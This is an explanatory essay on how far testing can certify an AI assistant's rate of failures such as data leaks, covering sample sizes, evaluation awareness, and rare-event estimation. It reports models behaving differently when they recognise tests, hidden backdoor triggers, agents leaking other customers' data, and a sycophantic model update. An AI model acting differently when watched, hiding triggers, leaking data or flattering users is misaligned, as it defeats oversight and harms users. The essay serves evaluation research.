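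If a model can distinguish the test conversations from other conversations drawn from D better than chance, the tests are not a random sample from D, because a random sample would look like any other conversations from D.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell evaluations from real use. It used 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model a series of questions about whether a transcript came from a test. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial model families the newest model scored highest.

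Taken at face value, the best score, 0.89, also implies that the total variation distance between the two collections is at least 0.53. The distance bound would then allow the failure rate to rise by 53 percentage points or more between test and use, which makes the bound practically useless here. However, the real transcripts came from public sources and may not resemble any particular company's traffic.

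Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their scores do not measure how often a model considers the question unprompted. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic turned the internal activity of its model Claude into readable text and looked for signs that Claude recognized a test. It found them on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions such as deleting important files, and less than 1% of the time in real conversations. In the destructive-action test, Claude never mentioned being tested, so reading its answers would not have revealed this.

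Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap in six open-weight models. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7. But when the models answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark three times each, at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of evaluation awareness.

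How much test recognition weakens the guarantee depends on how many tests the assistant recognises and which ones. Suppose it recognises 26% of its tests at random and always behaves well on those. The other 74% still work as tests, so 3,000 clean conversations count as about 2,220, and the bound rises only from 0.1% to 0.135%. If it recognises 99%, just 30 useful tests remain and the bound is about 9.5%. Even 26% recognition can badly weaken the guarantee if it is concentrated on the prompts that would otherwise cause a leak. This is a realistic worry because prompts written to provoke bad behaviour often look like tests.

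### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change only the cue that a model is being evaluated. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers, then repeated the measurement with a sentence at the start of each prompt saying it was part of an evaluation. The bias fell greatly in almost all the models. Most tests contain much weaker cues, though, and without the added sentence most of the models showed little or no clear sign of awareness that they were being evaluated.

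Recognizing a test can make a model look either safer or less safe. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, an unreviewed project covering 32,170 model outputs, added a system prompt saying that safety researchers were about to review the response. Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while Qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning on the prompts used for this comparison. Testers therefore can't correct for recognition by assuming that it always makes a model look safer.

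The same project compared existing prompts labelled as tests with prompts labelled as ordinary use. Across six models, refusals were 7.5 to 13 points more common on the test prompts. This is weaker evidence, since the two sets of prompts also differ in what they ask for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, using repeated answers to the same prompts. Refusals are more common among answers that mention being tested, but this is only a correlation. A model may mention a test because the request looks dangerous, and refuse for the same reason.

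Anthropic ran into this ambiguity when it suppressed the internal signs of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse, while other evaluations changed little. The system card, as thezvi quotes it in *Claude Opus 4.6*, says the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how it detects misuse, in which case it would also make that check with real users.

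A model can also detect a test without changing its behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of evaluation awareness was measured. A high detection score is a reason to doubt that the test inputs came from D, but it does not show how far or in which direction the measured failure rate is off.

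One remedy is to build tests from real traffic. Williams and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, removing the assistant's last reply and having the model under test write a new one. This keeps the customer's words, but the earlier replies still come from whichever model held the original conversation, and those replies shaped what the customer wrote next. Li and colleagues found that the original model's identity still affected how test-like a conversation seemed, even after they replaced up to nine of its last messages. To sample from D for a new version of its assistant, the company needs conversations that the new version has held from the beginning, for instance in a limited release to a small group of customers.

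## Does a bound on average loss cover a specific behaviour?

Even with a perfect random sample from D, a certificate bounds only the loss that the company chose to measure. The proofs require independent draws and losses in a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, but they don't depend on what the loss measures. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) applies the same procedure to wrong labels on photographs and to errors in predicted medical spending.

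With the 0-or-1 loss for leaks, the bound limits the leak rate. If the company instead converts customers' ratings of each conversation into a loss from 0 (fully helpful) to 1 (useless), the same formula bounds average unhelpfulness. A conversation in which the assistant solves the customer's problem but reveals a stranger's address can then have a loss of 0.

### From an average to a share of conversations

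An average does give some information about individual conversations. Suppose the certified average loss is at most 0.02, and the company wants to know how many conversations have a loss of 0.5 or more. Each of those adds at least 0.5 to the total, so if they made up more than 4% of conversations, they would push the average above 0.02 on their own. In general, if the average loss is at most L,

share of inputs with loss at least t ≤ L/t.

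This is Markov's inequality. It can't be improved without further information, because 4% of conversations might have a loss of exactly 0.5 and the rest a loss of 0. The bound weakens quickly as the threshold t falls. Up to 20% of conversations could have a loss of at least 0.1, and all of them could have a loss of at least 0.02.

The conversion covers a specific behaviour only if every occurrence of it has a loss of at least t. If a rude reply always adds at least 0.05 to the loss, up to 40% of conversations could contain one. If a leak adds nothing, the assistant could leak in every conversation and still have an average loss of zero.

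A company that has the individual scores can get a tighter bound by defining a new loss that is 1 for any score of 0.5 or more and 0 otherwise. If none of the 3,000 conversations reaches that threshold, the bound is 0.1% instead of 4%. The company has to choose the threshold before seeing the scores.

### Helpful assistants that leak

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) measured helpfulness and confidentiality separately. The researchers gave nine language models a simulated company database and asked them to do office tasks. They also asked for information that the models should have refused to give, including other customers' contact details and orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest completion rate on two customer-facing tasks, at 38.8%, but it refused only 0.4% of the confidential requests. No model refused more than 2.1% in single-turn tests. When the researchers added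 an instruction to decline such requests, Gemini's refusals rose to 24.2% and its task completion fell to 33.1%. These models are now old, and the figures are not leak rates, because the judge looked only for a refusal or some acknowledgement that the information was confidential. But the results show that a task-completion score can give no indication that a model rarely refuses confidential requests.

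More helpful agents can also be worse at protecting privacy. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) compared ten agents and found that those that completed more tasks also tended to collect more data that the task didn't require (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean identical rankings). GPT-5.1 was one exception. It completed 85.7% of its tasks, about as many as Claude Sonnet 4, but revealed data under later questioning 32 percentage points less often.

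A company can use one loss as a limit and another to choose between models. In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) tested 20 system prompts for a chatbot on 3,500 user queries. They required, at 95% confidence, that at least 92.5% of replies score below 0.05 for toxicity. The prompt that was most helpful on average broke this limit on new data, but the most helpful prompt among those the procedure had certified as meeting the limit stayed within it.

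Testing can give a bound on a specific behaviour only if someone has thought to measure it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. The company's evaluations generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release. More test conversations would not have produced a bound on sycophancy, because none of the scores measured it.

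### What counts as a leak?

After choosing to measure leaks, the company still needs a rule for scoring each conversation 0 or 1. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) counts a full leak when a message to the user contains a value, such as an order number or email address, that appears in another customer's records but not in the user's own. It separately counts messages that name only the other customer's street. A rule that checks only the final answer will miss some leaks, because an agent can expose data at any step, including tool calls (*Agents That Know Too Much*, 2026). *AgentCIScope* (2026) counts a task as leaking if any protected detail reaches a forbidden outside destination. It ran each of its 936 tasks five times per agent, and the repeats revealed leaks that a single run had missed, so the company must also specify how many runs its rate refers to.

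The test must also make a leak possible. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* examines tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent can look up an account by name and zip code. No two customers in the original tasks share both, so the benchmark could not show what happens when the lookup finds the wrong person. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the first. When the lookup returned the second customer's account, agents changed the wrong records and leaked data. The absence of leaks on the original tasks is therefore little evidence of how an agent would behave at a company whose customers sometimes share a name and zip code.

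### Severity and the cap on the loss

A loss of 0 or 1 doesn't reflect how serious a leak is. Suppose two assistants each leak in 0.1% of conversations. The first reveals a street name, which costs $10 per leak, and the second reveals a full payment record, which costs $10,000. They have the same failure rate, but their expected costs per conversation are one cent and $10. *AgentLeak* (2026) therefore defines a severity-weighted score alongside its leak rate.

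The company could use the cost as the loss, but only if the cost has a maximum. Suppose one conversation in a million exposes the entire customer database. A sample of 3,000 conversations has a 99.7% chance of missing it. If the exposure costs $1 million, it adds $1 to the average cost per conversation, and if it costs $1 billion, it adds $1,000. A sample that misses the exposure is the same in both cases. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) uses an argument of this kind to show that sampling alone can't bound the average of a quantity with no known maximum. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos et al.) presents the general result, the Bahadur–Savage theorem.

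If the maximum cost is $1 million, 3,000 conversations without a leak limit the average cost to about $1,000 per conversation (0.1% of the maximum). That bound is weak if most leaks are minor, but a record with no leaks gives no evidence of how bad they would be. A disaster that costs more than $1 million counts as only $1 million in the loss.

Some certificates focus on the worst cases. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that ordinary averages are unsuitable for rare, serious harms, and recommends conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a chosen worst share of cases. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.02 on every input, while another has a loss of 1 on 2% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.02 overall, but over the worst 5% of inputs the first averages 0.02 and the second 0.4. The toxicity limit in *Prompt Risk Control* applies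 to a percentile instead, so it doesn't restrict how toxic the remaining 7.5% of replies can be.

CVaR is also an average, so it still needs a maximum loss and dilutes very rare failures. A failure on one input in a million adds at most 0.00002 to the average over the worst 5%.

### Certifying a list of behaviours

The same 3,000 conversations can test for several behaviours. As with several models, the company can have 95% confidence in K bounds at once if it gives each a δ of 5%/K. With no failures of any kind, each bound is about 0.18% for ten behaviours and 0.25% for a hundred. (How many tests a rare behaviour needs is a separate question.)

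*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies a defence on 50 harmful prompts, each at 99% confidence. It does not divide δ among the prompts, and it explicitly makes no claim that all 50 certificates hold at once. The union bound guarantees only 50% confidence that they do.

The company can avoid dividing δ by defining a single loss that is 1 if any of the ten behaviours occurs. A clean record then limits their combined rate, and therefore each separate rate, to 0.1%. This is less useful if one behaviour is common. If 2% of replies are rude, the combined bound can't fall below 2%, even if the assistant never leaks.

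*Learn then Test* offers the other way, which allows a separate limit for each behaviour, such as 0.1% for leaks and 3% for rudeness. The company tests every behaviour at the full δ of 5% and deploys the assistant only if it passes every test. If the true leak rate is above its limit, the assistant has at most a 5% chance of passing the leak test, and the other tests can only make deployment less likely. But if the assistant fails any test, this rule gives no guarantee for the other behaviours.

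The company must fix the list and the definitions before it looks at the test data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) notes that statistical theory assumes this, but in practice analysts think of new questions after exploring their data. Suppose the company finds one conversation in which the assistant named another customer's street, decides that this isn't really a leak, and reports no leaks. If it would excuse any single failure this way, an assistant that leaks in 0.1% of conversations has about a 20% chance of getting the certificate, instead of 5%.

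If someone first notices a behaviour in the test data, bounding its rate requires a fresh sample or a larger penalty in the bound. The company could decide in advance to allow any definition of ten words from a 1,000-word vocabulary, as long as each definition determines how to label every conversation. There are 1,000^10 such definitions, so the union bound gives an upper limit of 2.4% on the failure rate for any definition with no failures in the test data, even if the company picks it afterwards. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers a more data-efficient method based on differential privacy, which adds noise to results so that they reveal little about any single test case. This lets analysts keep running new analyses on the same test data.

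### Two models that no sample can separate

No number of conversations without a leak can prove that the assistant never leaks on any input, though a single leak disproves it. A copy of the assistant could behave identically except that it reveals any record when a message contains a certain 20-character code. If the code appears in one conversation in a million, a sample of 3,000 will almost certainly miss it, and the two assistants will produce the same evidence. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) relies on the same fact, that no analysis of n samples can reliably distinguish two distributions that differ by much less than 1/n.

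As with the model trained on a trigger phrase, the certificate is correct but does not protect against someone who knows the code and can type it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor that no efficient tester can find by querying the model.

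Proving that a model can fail is easier than proving that it can't. Nazeri and colleagues treat all possible replies to a prompt as a tree that branches at each token. Their algorithm searches for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities. If the judge correctly labels those branches as harmful, the total is guaranteed to be a lower bound on the probability of harm, even if the search is incomplete. Ruling out harm would require checking the remaining branches too, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 replies of 20 tokens.

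### Properties that no single conversation reveals

A loss scores one conversation at a time, but some security requirements concern several conversations together. Computer scientists call these requirements hyperproperties, a term that *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) traces to Clarkson and Schneider in 2008. One example is noninterference, which requires that what one party sees does not depend on what another party does in secret. A similar rule for the assistant would be that its replies to a customer must never depend on anyone else's private data. A reply such as "I can't discuss that order" might break this rule by confirming that the order exists, even without quoting any private data.

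The company can test whether one customer's data affects replies to another by comparing pairs of runs, because two runs are enough to expose a violation. It runs each conversation twice with the same random seed, changes the other customer's data in between, and sets the loss to 1 if the replies differ. If 3,000 random pairs show no difference, the usual bound of 0.1% applies to the share of pairs that differ.

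An aim is harder to test than a relation between two runs. An assistant may protect customers' data because its training gave it that goal, or only because leaks lead to correction, and its conversations could be the same either way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even a complete description of an agent's behaviour doesn't determine its goals, because different goals combined with different ways of planning can produce the same behaviour. A preference for simple explanations doesn't settle which combination is right, so they conclude that some assumptions about the agent must come from outside the observations.

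Santos-Grueiro (2026) reaches a related result for models that can recognise tests in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. Under stated assumptions, good behaviour in a finite set of tests shows only that a model belongs to the group of models that would pass them, some of which may behave differently elsewhere. His example is a small fine-tuned Llama model that complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation, but not when the signal was only implied.

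A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, so the company can test for one if it can create those conditions. "The assistant would leak if a caller claimed to be a police officer" describes a failure rate on conversations with such callers, which the company can sample. The certificate for leaks on D itself doesn't depend on a theory of the assistant's aims. Such a theory becomes relevant when the company wants to predict behaviour in conditions it can't reproduce.

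### What structural knowledge would add

To extend a result from a sample to every input, the company needs a reason why untested inputs must behave like tested ones. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* gets this from a defence that randomly alters each prompt before checking it. Two prompts that differ by a few tokens often turn into the same altered text, so the defence must flag them at similar rates. Testing a million random alterations of one prompt can therefore support a guarantee for every prompt close enough to it, but not for prompts further away. Computing the full set of guarantees took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors.

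Structural assumptions can also extend a guarantee from single turns to whole conversations. If each turn is safe with probability at least 99% whatever came before, a 20-turn conversation is safe throughout with probability at least 0.99^20, or about 82%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) derives tighter bounds by assuming that conversations fall into a limited number of modes and that the safety margin changes in a regular way from turn to turn. To use these bounds, the company would need evidence that its conversations meet both assumptions.

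Formal verification would replace sampling with a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) provides a language for stating and checking requirements that compare several runs, including security policies. But such proofs need a usable mathematical description of the system. Nazeri and colleagues explain that existing techniques don't readily apply to language models because the space of inputs and outputs is too large and generation is random.

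The software around the model is often simple enough to verify. If the account database returns only the logged-in customer's records, the assistant can't read anyone else's data from it, whatever the customer types. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* includes such lookups, and some of the zero rates it reports follow from the design, so they don't need testing to establish. The company would still have to check every other way data could reach the assistant, such as notes saved from earlier conversations.

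## How many tests does it take to rule out a rare failure?

Passing every test rules out a failure rate only if a model with that rate would probably have failed at least one, so ruling out rarer failures takes more tests. The table gives the number of random tests needed to support each limit at 95% confidence, using the same multiplication that gave the 0.1% limit for the assistant's 3,000 conversations.

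| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.7 billion |

A model's failure rate has to be far below the limit for it to pass reliably. An assistant that leaks once in 2,000 conversations is well within a limit of one in 1,000, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 conversations without a leak. To have a 95% chance, it would have to leak less than once in about 58,000 conversations. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the true rate is above the limit.

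### When some tests fail

If some tests fail, the company can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. For x failures in n tests, the two ends of the interval are the rates that satisfy

P(at most x failures in n tests, at the upper rate) = δ/2,

P(at least x failures in n tests, at the lower rate) = δ/2.

For example, if three of the 3,000 conversations leak, the observed rate is 0.1% and the interval runs from 0.02% to 0.29%. The upper end is the true rate at which only 2.5% of samples would contain three leaks or fewer, and the lower end is the true rate at which only 2.5% would contain three or more. The procedure captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples. It uses the exact probability of each count, so it works for small samples and rare failures. Hoeffding's inequality would give an upper limit of about 2.3% for the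 same data.

A company that needs only an upper limit can assign the whole 5% chance of error to that side, which lowers the limit from 0.29% to 0.26%. Nazeri and colleagues keep the two-sided version even when there are no failures. Their formula for that case, 1 − (δ/2)^(1/n), gives a limit of 0.12% for 3,000 conversations without a failure, instead of the one-sided 0.1%.

The company has to fix the number of tests in advance. Otherwise, it might plan 2,995 tests, see one leak, and extend the test to 4,742 conversations because the table allows one failure at that size. An assistant that leaks in 0.1% of conversations could then pass with either no leaks in the first 2,995 conversations or one leak in all 4,742, so its total chance of passing would be about 7.6% instead of 5%.

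### From a rate to a deployment

If the assistant handles a million conversations a day, a certified limit of 0.1% allows an average of 1,000 leaks a day. To certify an average of at most one leak a day, the company needs a limit of one in a million, which requires about 3 million tests without a leak.

Certifying that there will probably be no leak at all takes many more tests. The chance of no leak in N conversations is (1 − p)^N, which is at least 95% only if p is below about 0.051/N. Certifying a rate that low takes about 58N tests without a leak. For one day's million conversations, that is 58 million tests, or nearly two months of the assistant's traffic. For a year of conversations, it is about 21 billion tests.

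The factor of 60 comes from requiring 95% twice, once for the certificate and once for the period of use. Weaker promises take fewer tests:

- Before testing, the company could require only that the joint chance of passing the test and then leaking in the next N conversations is at most 5%. If q is the chance of no leak in N conversations, the joint chance after 7N tests is q^7 × (1 − q), which never exceeds 4.9%. So 7N tests are enough, whatever the true rate.
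- Someone who considered all failure rates equally likely before testing would need about 19N clean tests to give a 95% probability to N further conversations without a leak.

As before, the joint chance doesn't limit the risk from a model that has already passed, and the Bayesian figure depends on the prior.

### Scattered failures and simultaneous failures

Two assistants that each handle a million conversations a day can have the same average failure rate of 0.1% but fail in very different patterns. One might leak in about 1,000 scattered conversations every day. The other might work perfectly for 999 days and then leak in every conversation on the next. The second pattern is possible because the copies of a model usually share their weights and tools, so a fault in the account lookup affects all of them at once.

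If the company draws all 3,000 test conversations on one day, it has a 99.9% chance of missing the bad day. The conversations are a random sample from that day, but not from D. To certify that such days are rarer than one in 1,000, the company would need to test on about 3,000 separate days and find no failures, which would take more than eight years.

Shared failures also limit how much a backup can help. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that separately written programs tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose the assistant and a separately built checker each fail on 10% of a hard 1% of conversations and never on the rest. Each then fails on 0.1% of conversations overall. If their failures were unrelated, they would fail together once in a million conversations. Because they share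 the hard cases, they fail together once in 10,000, even if their failures within those cases are unrelated. The paper cites experiments in which using several versions of a program improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

A clean record can also be weaker evidence if the tests are dependent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes a system by two unknown probabilities, the probability that a run fails and the probability that it fails if the previous run did. These are equal if runs are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) found that assuming independence can give the most optimistic confidence consistent with an assessor's beliefs. When the assessor allows for dependence, the most cautious confidence rises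 at first as clean tests accumulate, but can then fall towards zero. This is because even a system that rarely fails should eventually fail if its runs are independent, so a very long clean record may fit better with a system whose failures come in long streaks that the tests happened to miss.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Reliability engineers faced the same limits long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a common requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

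They then ask what a failure-free test shows. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a system runs for a further time t without failure, after a clean test of length t₀, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it needs a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. An observer can start with a stronger belief in the system's reliability, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. In one example, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours after testing for only 1,000 must believe in nearly that figure before the test begins.

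A good development process doesn't easily justify that belief. If the same method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, a similar calculation gives the next one an 11/12 chance of success, or about 92%, assuming the next project resembles the earlier ones.

Fixing each fault as it appears makes a program more reliable, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini report data from a command and control system in which 12 times as much testing improved the estimated time to the next failure only 3.6-fold. Common faults tend to appear first, so the remaining ones are rare and take longer to find. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

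*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long such tests would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers should expect to wait over a million years for the first failure when running one copy, and 114 years when running 10,000. The paper also fits a trend to the failure probability of a program, which fell from 98% to 0.08% per input as testers removed faults. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 removals, but finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

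They allow one exception, for a system that receives inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. Chat assistants also have an advantage over aircraft, because a company can run many simulated conversations in parallel. But handling a million conversations a day, which makes fast testing possible, also requires a low failure rate. Returning to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that cheaper computing has made very long tests more feasible, so more of the remaining doubt concerns the test setup and the judge. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit, because what engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence.

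*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

If deaths do occur, testing takes far more miles. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. If a fleet's death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, a test of about 5 billion miles has only a 50% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. More common events are easier to test. For example, 3.9 million miles without an injury would support the claim that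 the fleet's injury rate is no higher than the human rate. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't establish safety with respect to deaths, and recommend adding simulations, other tests and pilot studies.

### What prior evidence can save

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reply with conservative Bayesian inference. In the earlier example, θ was the probability that the assistant never leaks. Here it is the probability that the failure rate is at most some engineering goal ε. The assessor might base it on simulations, or on verifying a simple subsystem that stops the car safely. After n miles without a failure, the probability that the rate is at most p, for any p above ε, is at least

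θ(1 − ε)^n / (θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n).

Zhao and colleagues mention the goal of making a car 100 times safer than human drivers. With that goal, an assessor who starts at θ = 90% needs about 69 million clean miles to be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as humans, a quarter of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated. At θ = 50%, the assessor needs about 273 million, almost as many as in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The 95% here is the probability that the car is at least as safe as humans, given the assessor's beliefs, which is different from what 95% means in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

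The method can also handle records with a few failures, which Zhao and colleagues consider essential for self-driving cars. But it can't establish a failure rate below ε, no matter how long the system runs without failing. The assessor has said only that the rate is probably at most ε, so the least favourable prior can put all of that probability at ε itself. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too strict to verify in practice.

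Evidence from an earlier setting can also help, but only to a limited extent. In a worked example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a car has completed 200 clean scenarios in a new area. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from its old area raises confidence that the car meets the target from 84% to about 90%. More scenarios from the old area would add little, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit how far that evidence can raise confidence.

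### Estimating rare failures without waiting for them

A pass-or-fail record leaves out much of what a language model computes. Anyone with access to the model can also see the probability of each token and the internal activity that produced it. Several methods use this information to estimate failure rates far below what ordinary sampling can measure.

Importance sampling draws outputs from a different model, called the proposal, that fails more often. It then corrects for the difference by weighting each failure by

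(probability under the real model) / (probability under the proposal).

The average of these weights, counting zero for outputs that aren't failures, estimates the real failure rate. Suppose the assistant leaks in one of every million replies to some prompt, and the proposal leaks in half of its replies. If the proposal makes every leaking reply 500,000 times as likely, 3,000 samples will contain about 1,500 leaks, each with a weight of 1/500,000. The estimate is one in a million, with a typical error of about 2%. Ordinary sampling would need about 3 billion replies to be that precise.

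Angell, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply this method to one query at a time, with an unsafe model as the proposal. For some of their queries, harmful replies appeared only after 10,000 or more ordinary samples. They explain that the main difficulty is finding an unsafe model that produces the same harmful behaviours as the model being tested. If half of the assistant's leak probability came from a kind of reply that the proposal almost never writes, the 3,000 samples would probably miss it entirely. The estimate would then be half the true rate, and the samples would give no sign of the error.

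Importance sampling does give a weak lower bound on the failure rate. The estimate is an average of nonnegative weights, and its expected value is the true rate, or less if the proposal can't produce some failures. By Markov's inequality, the estimate is therefore 20 or more times the true rate in at most 5% of samples. An estimate of one in a million supports, at 95% confidence, a true rate of at least one in 20 million. There is no similar upper bound, because the proposal may have missed a common kind of failure.

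*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies random inputs instead of a fixed query. It estimates how often a small model that always picks the most likely next token will pick one particular token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies the same problem for probabilities from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion, and calls ordinary sampling infeasible in that range.

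Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. Importance sampling over inputs searches for text that produces the token and reweights it. Extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and uses it to estimate the chance of the rare event. In one set of results covering eight kinds of text, the two importance-sampling methods had average error scores of 2.2 and 3.3, against 3.8 for the better extrapolation method and 6.5 for a constant guess. The ranking changed with the kind of text. On Spanish text, for example, extrapolation beat one of the importance-sampling methods. A company that can't check the true rate would not know which method to trust for its own inputs.

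Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. For each test query, they find the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour, which can be positive even if the behaviour never appears. They then forecast how high this probability will be for the worst query in a much larger set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that under fairly general conditions the worst query among n has a failure probability p_n that roughly follows

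log(1/p_n) = C × n^(−a),

where C and a are constants that they estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test.

As an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a failure probability of 10^(−9), and the worst of 1,000 has 10^(−6). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 9 to 6, and under the formula it does so again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast failure probability for the worst of a million queries is then about 10^(−1.8), or 1.7%. This is a substantial risk in use, even though no query in the test had more than a one-in-a-million chance of failing.

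This is also an estimate without a guarantee. Jones and colleagues note that the forecast depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the test, since only ten of them determine it, and that the test may be too small to show the true shape of the extremes. A model with a secret trigger phrase breaks the assumption. Its failure probability would jump when the phrase appeared, and queries without the phrase would show no trend toward the jump.

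### A certain lower bound for one prompt

The tree search by Nazeri and colleagues gives a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply, with no confidence parameter. A language model computes the probability of every possible next token, so multiplying these probabilities along one branch of the tree of replies gives the exact probability of that branch. Because a model can't write two different replies at once, the probabilities of different harmful branches can be added. If a search finds two harmful replies with probabilities of 3 and 2 in 10 million, the total probability of harm is at least 5 in 10 million.

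Nazeri and colleagues also assume that once a reply becomes harmful, it stays harmful however it continues. The search can therefore stop at the first harmful point on a branch and count all continuations from there as harmful at once.

The same method could in principle give an upper bound that holds with certainty, which is 1 minus the total probability of the replies known to be harmless. But the tree is usually too large to search far enough for this bound to be useful. If the search had confirmed harmless replies with a total probability of 4%, the upper bound would still be 96%. Nazeri and colleagues therefore compute the upper bound from random samples using the Clopper–Pearson interval, so it again depends on a confidence parameter.

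Seven experiments tested Phi-4 and two Llama models, each with one fixed prompt and several decoding settings. Sampling and the tree search were each limited to 1,000 generated tokens. The table shows four of the results.

| Model and temperature | 95% interval from sampling | Certain lower bound from the search |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, 1.0 | 0 to 28.4% | 3 × 10^(−14) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 0.8 | 0 to 4.9% | 6 × 10^(−7) |
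| Llama 3.1 8B, 1.0 (first prompt) | 2.4% to 20.7% | 4 × 10^(−9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1.0 (second prompt) | 2.7% to 23.5% | 6 × 10^(−16) |

In the first two rows, sampling found no harmful replies, but the search proved they were possible. The intervals are wide because the budget of 1,000 tokens covers at most a few dozen replies. Even in the second row, where the search did best, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.00006% to 4.9%, about an 80,000-fold range. For the same model and prompt at a temperature of 0.2, the lower bound was only about 4 × 10^(−19).

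In the last two rows, harmful replies were common enough for sampling to find them, and sampling gave lower bounds millions to trillions of times higher than the search did. The search's bounds were still correct, but the search had found only a tiny part of the total probability of harmful replies. A very small lower bound is therefore no evidence that a model is safe.

In most of the experiments, a reply counted as harmful if it contained a word from a fixed list, and the lower bound is certain only if that rule labels replies correctly. The harmful replies the search finds can serve as training data to make the model safer. To certify that a single prompt causes a leak less than once in a million replies, the company still needs about 3 million clean replies to that prompt.

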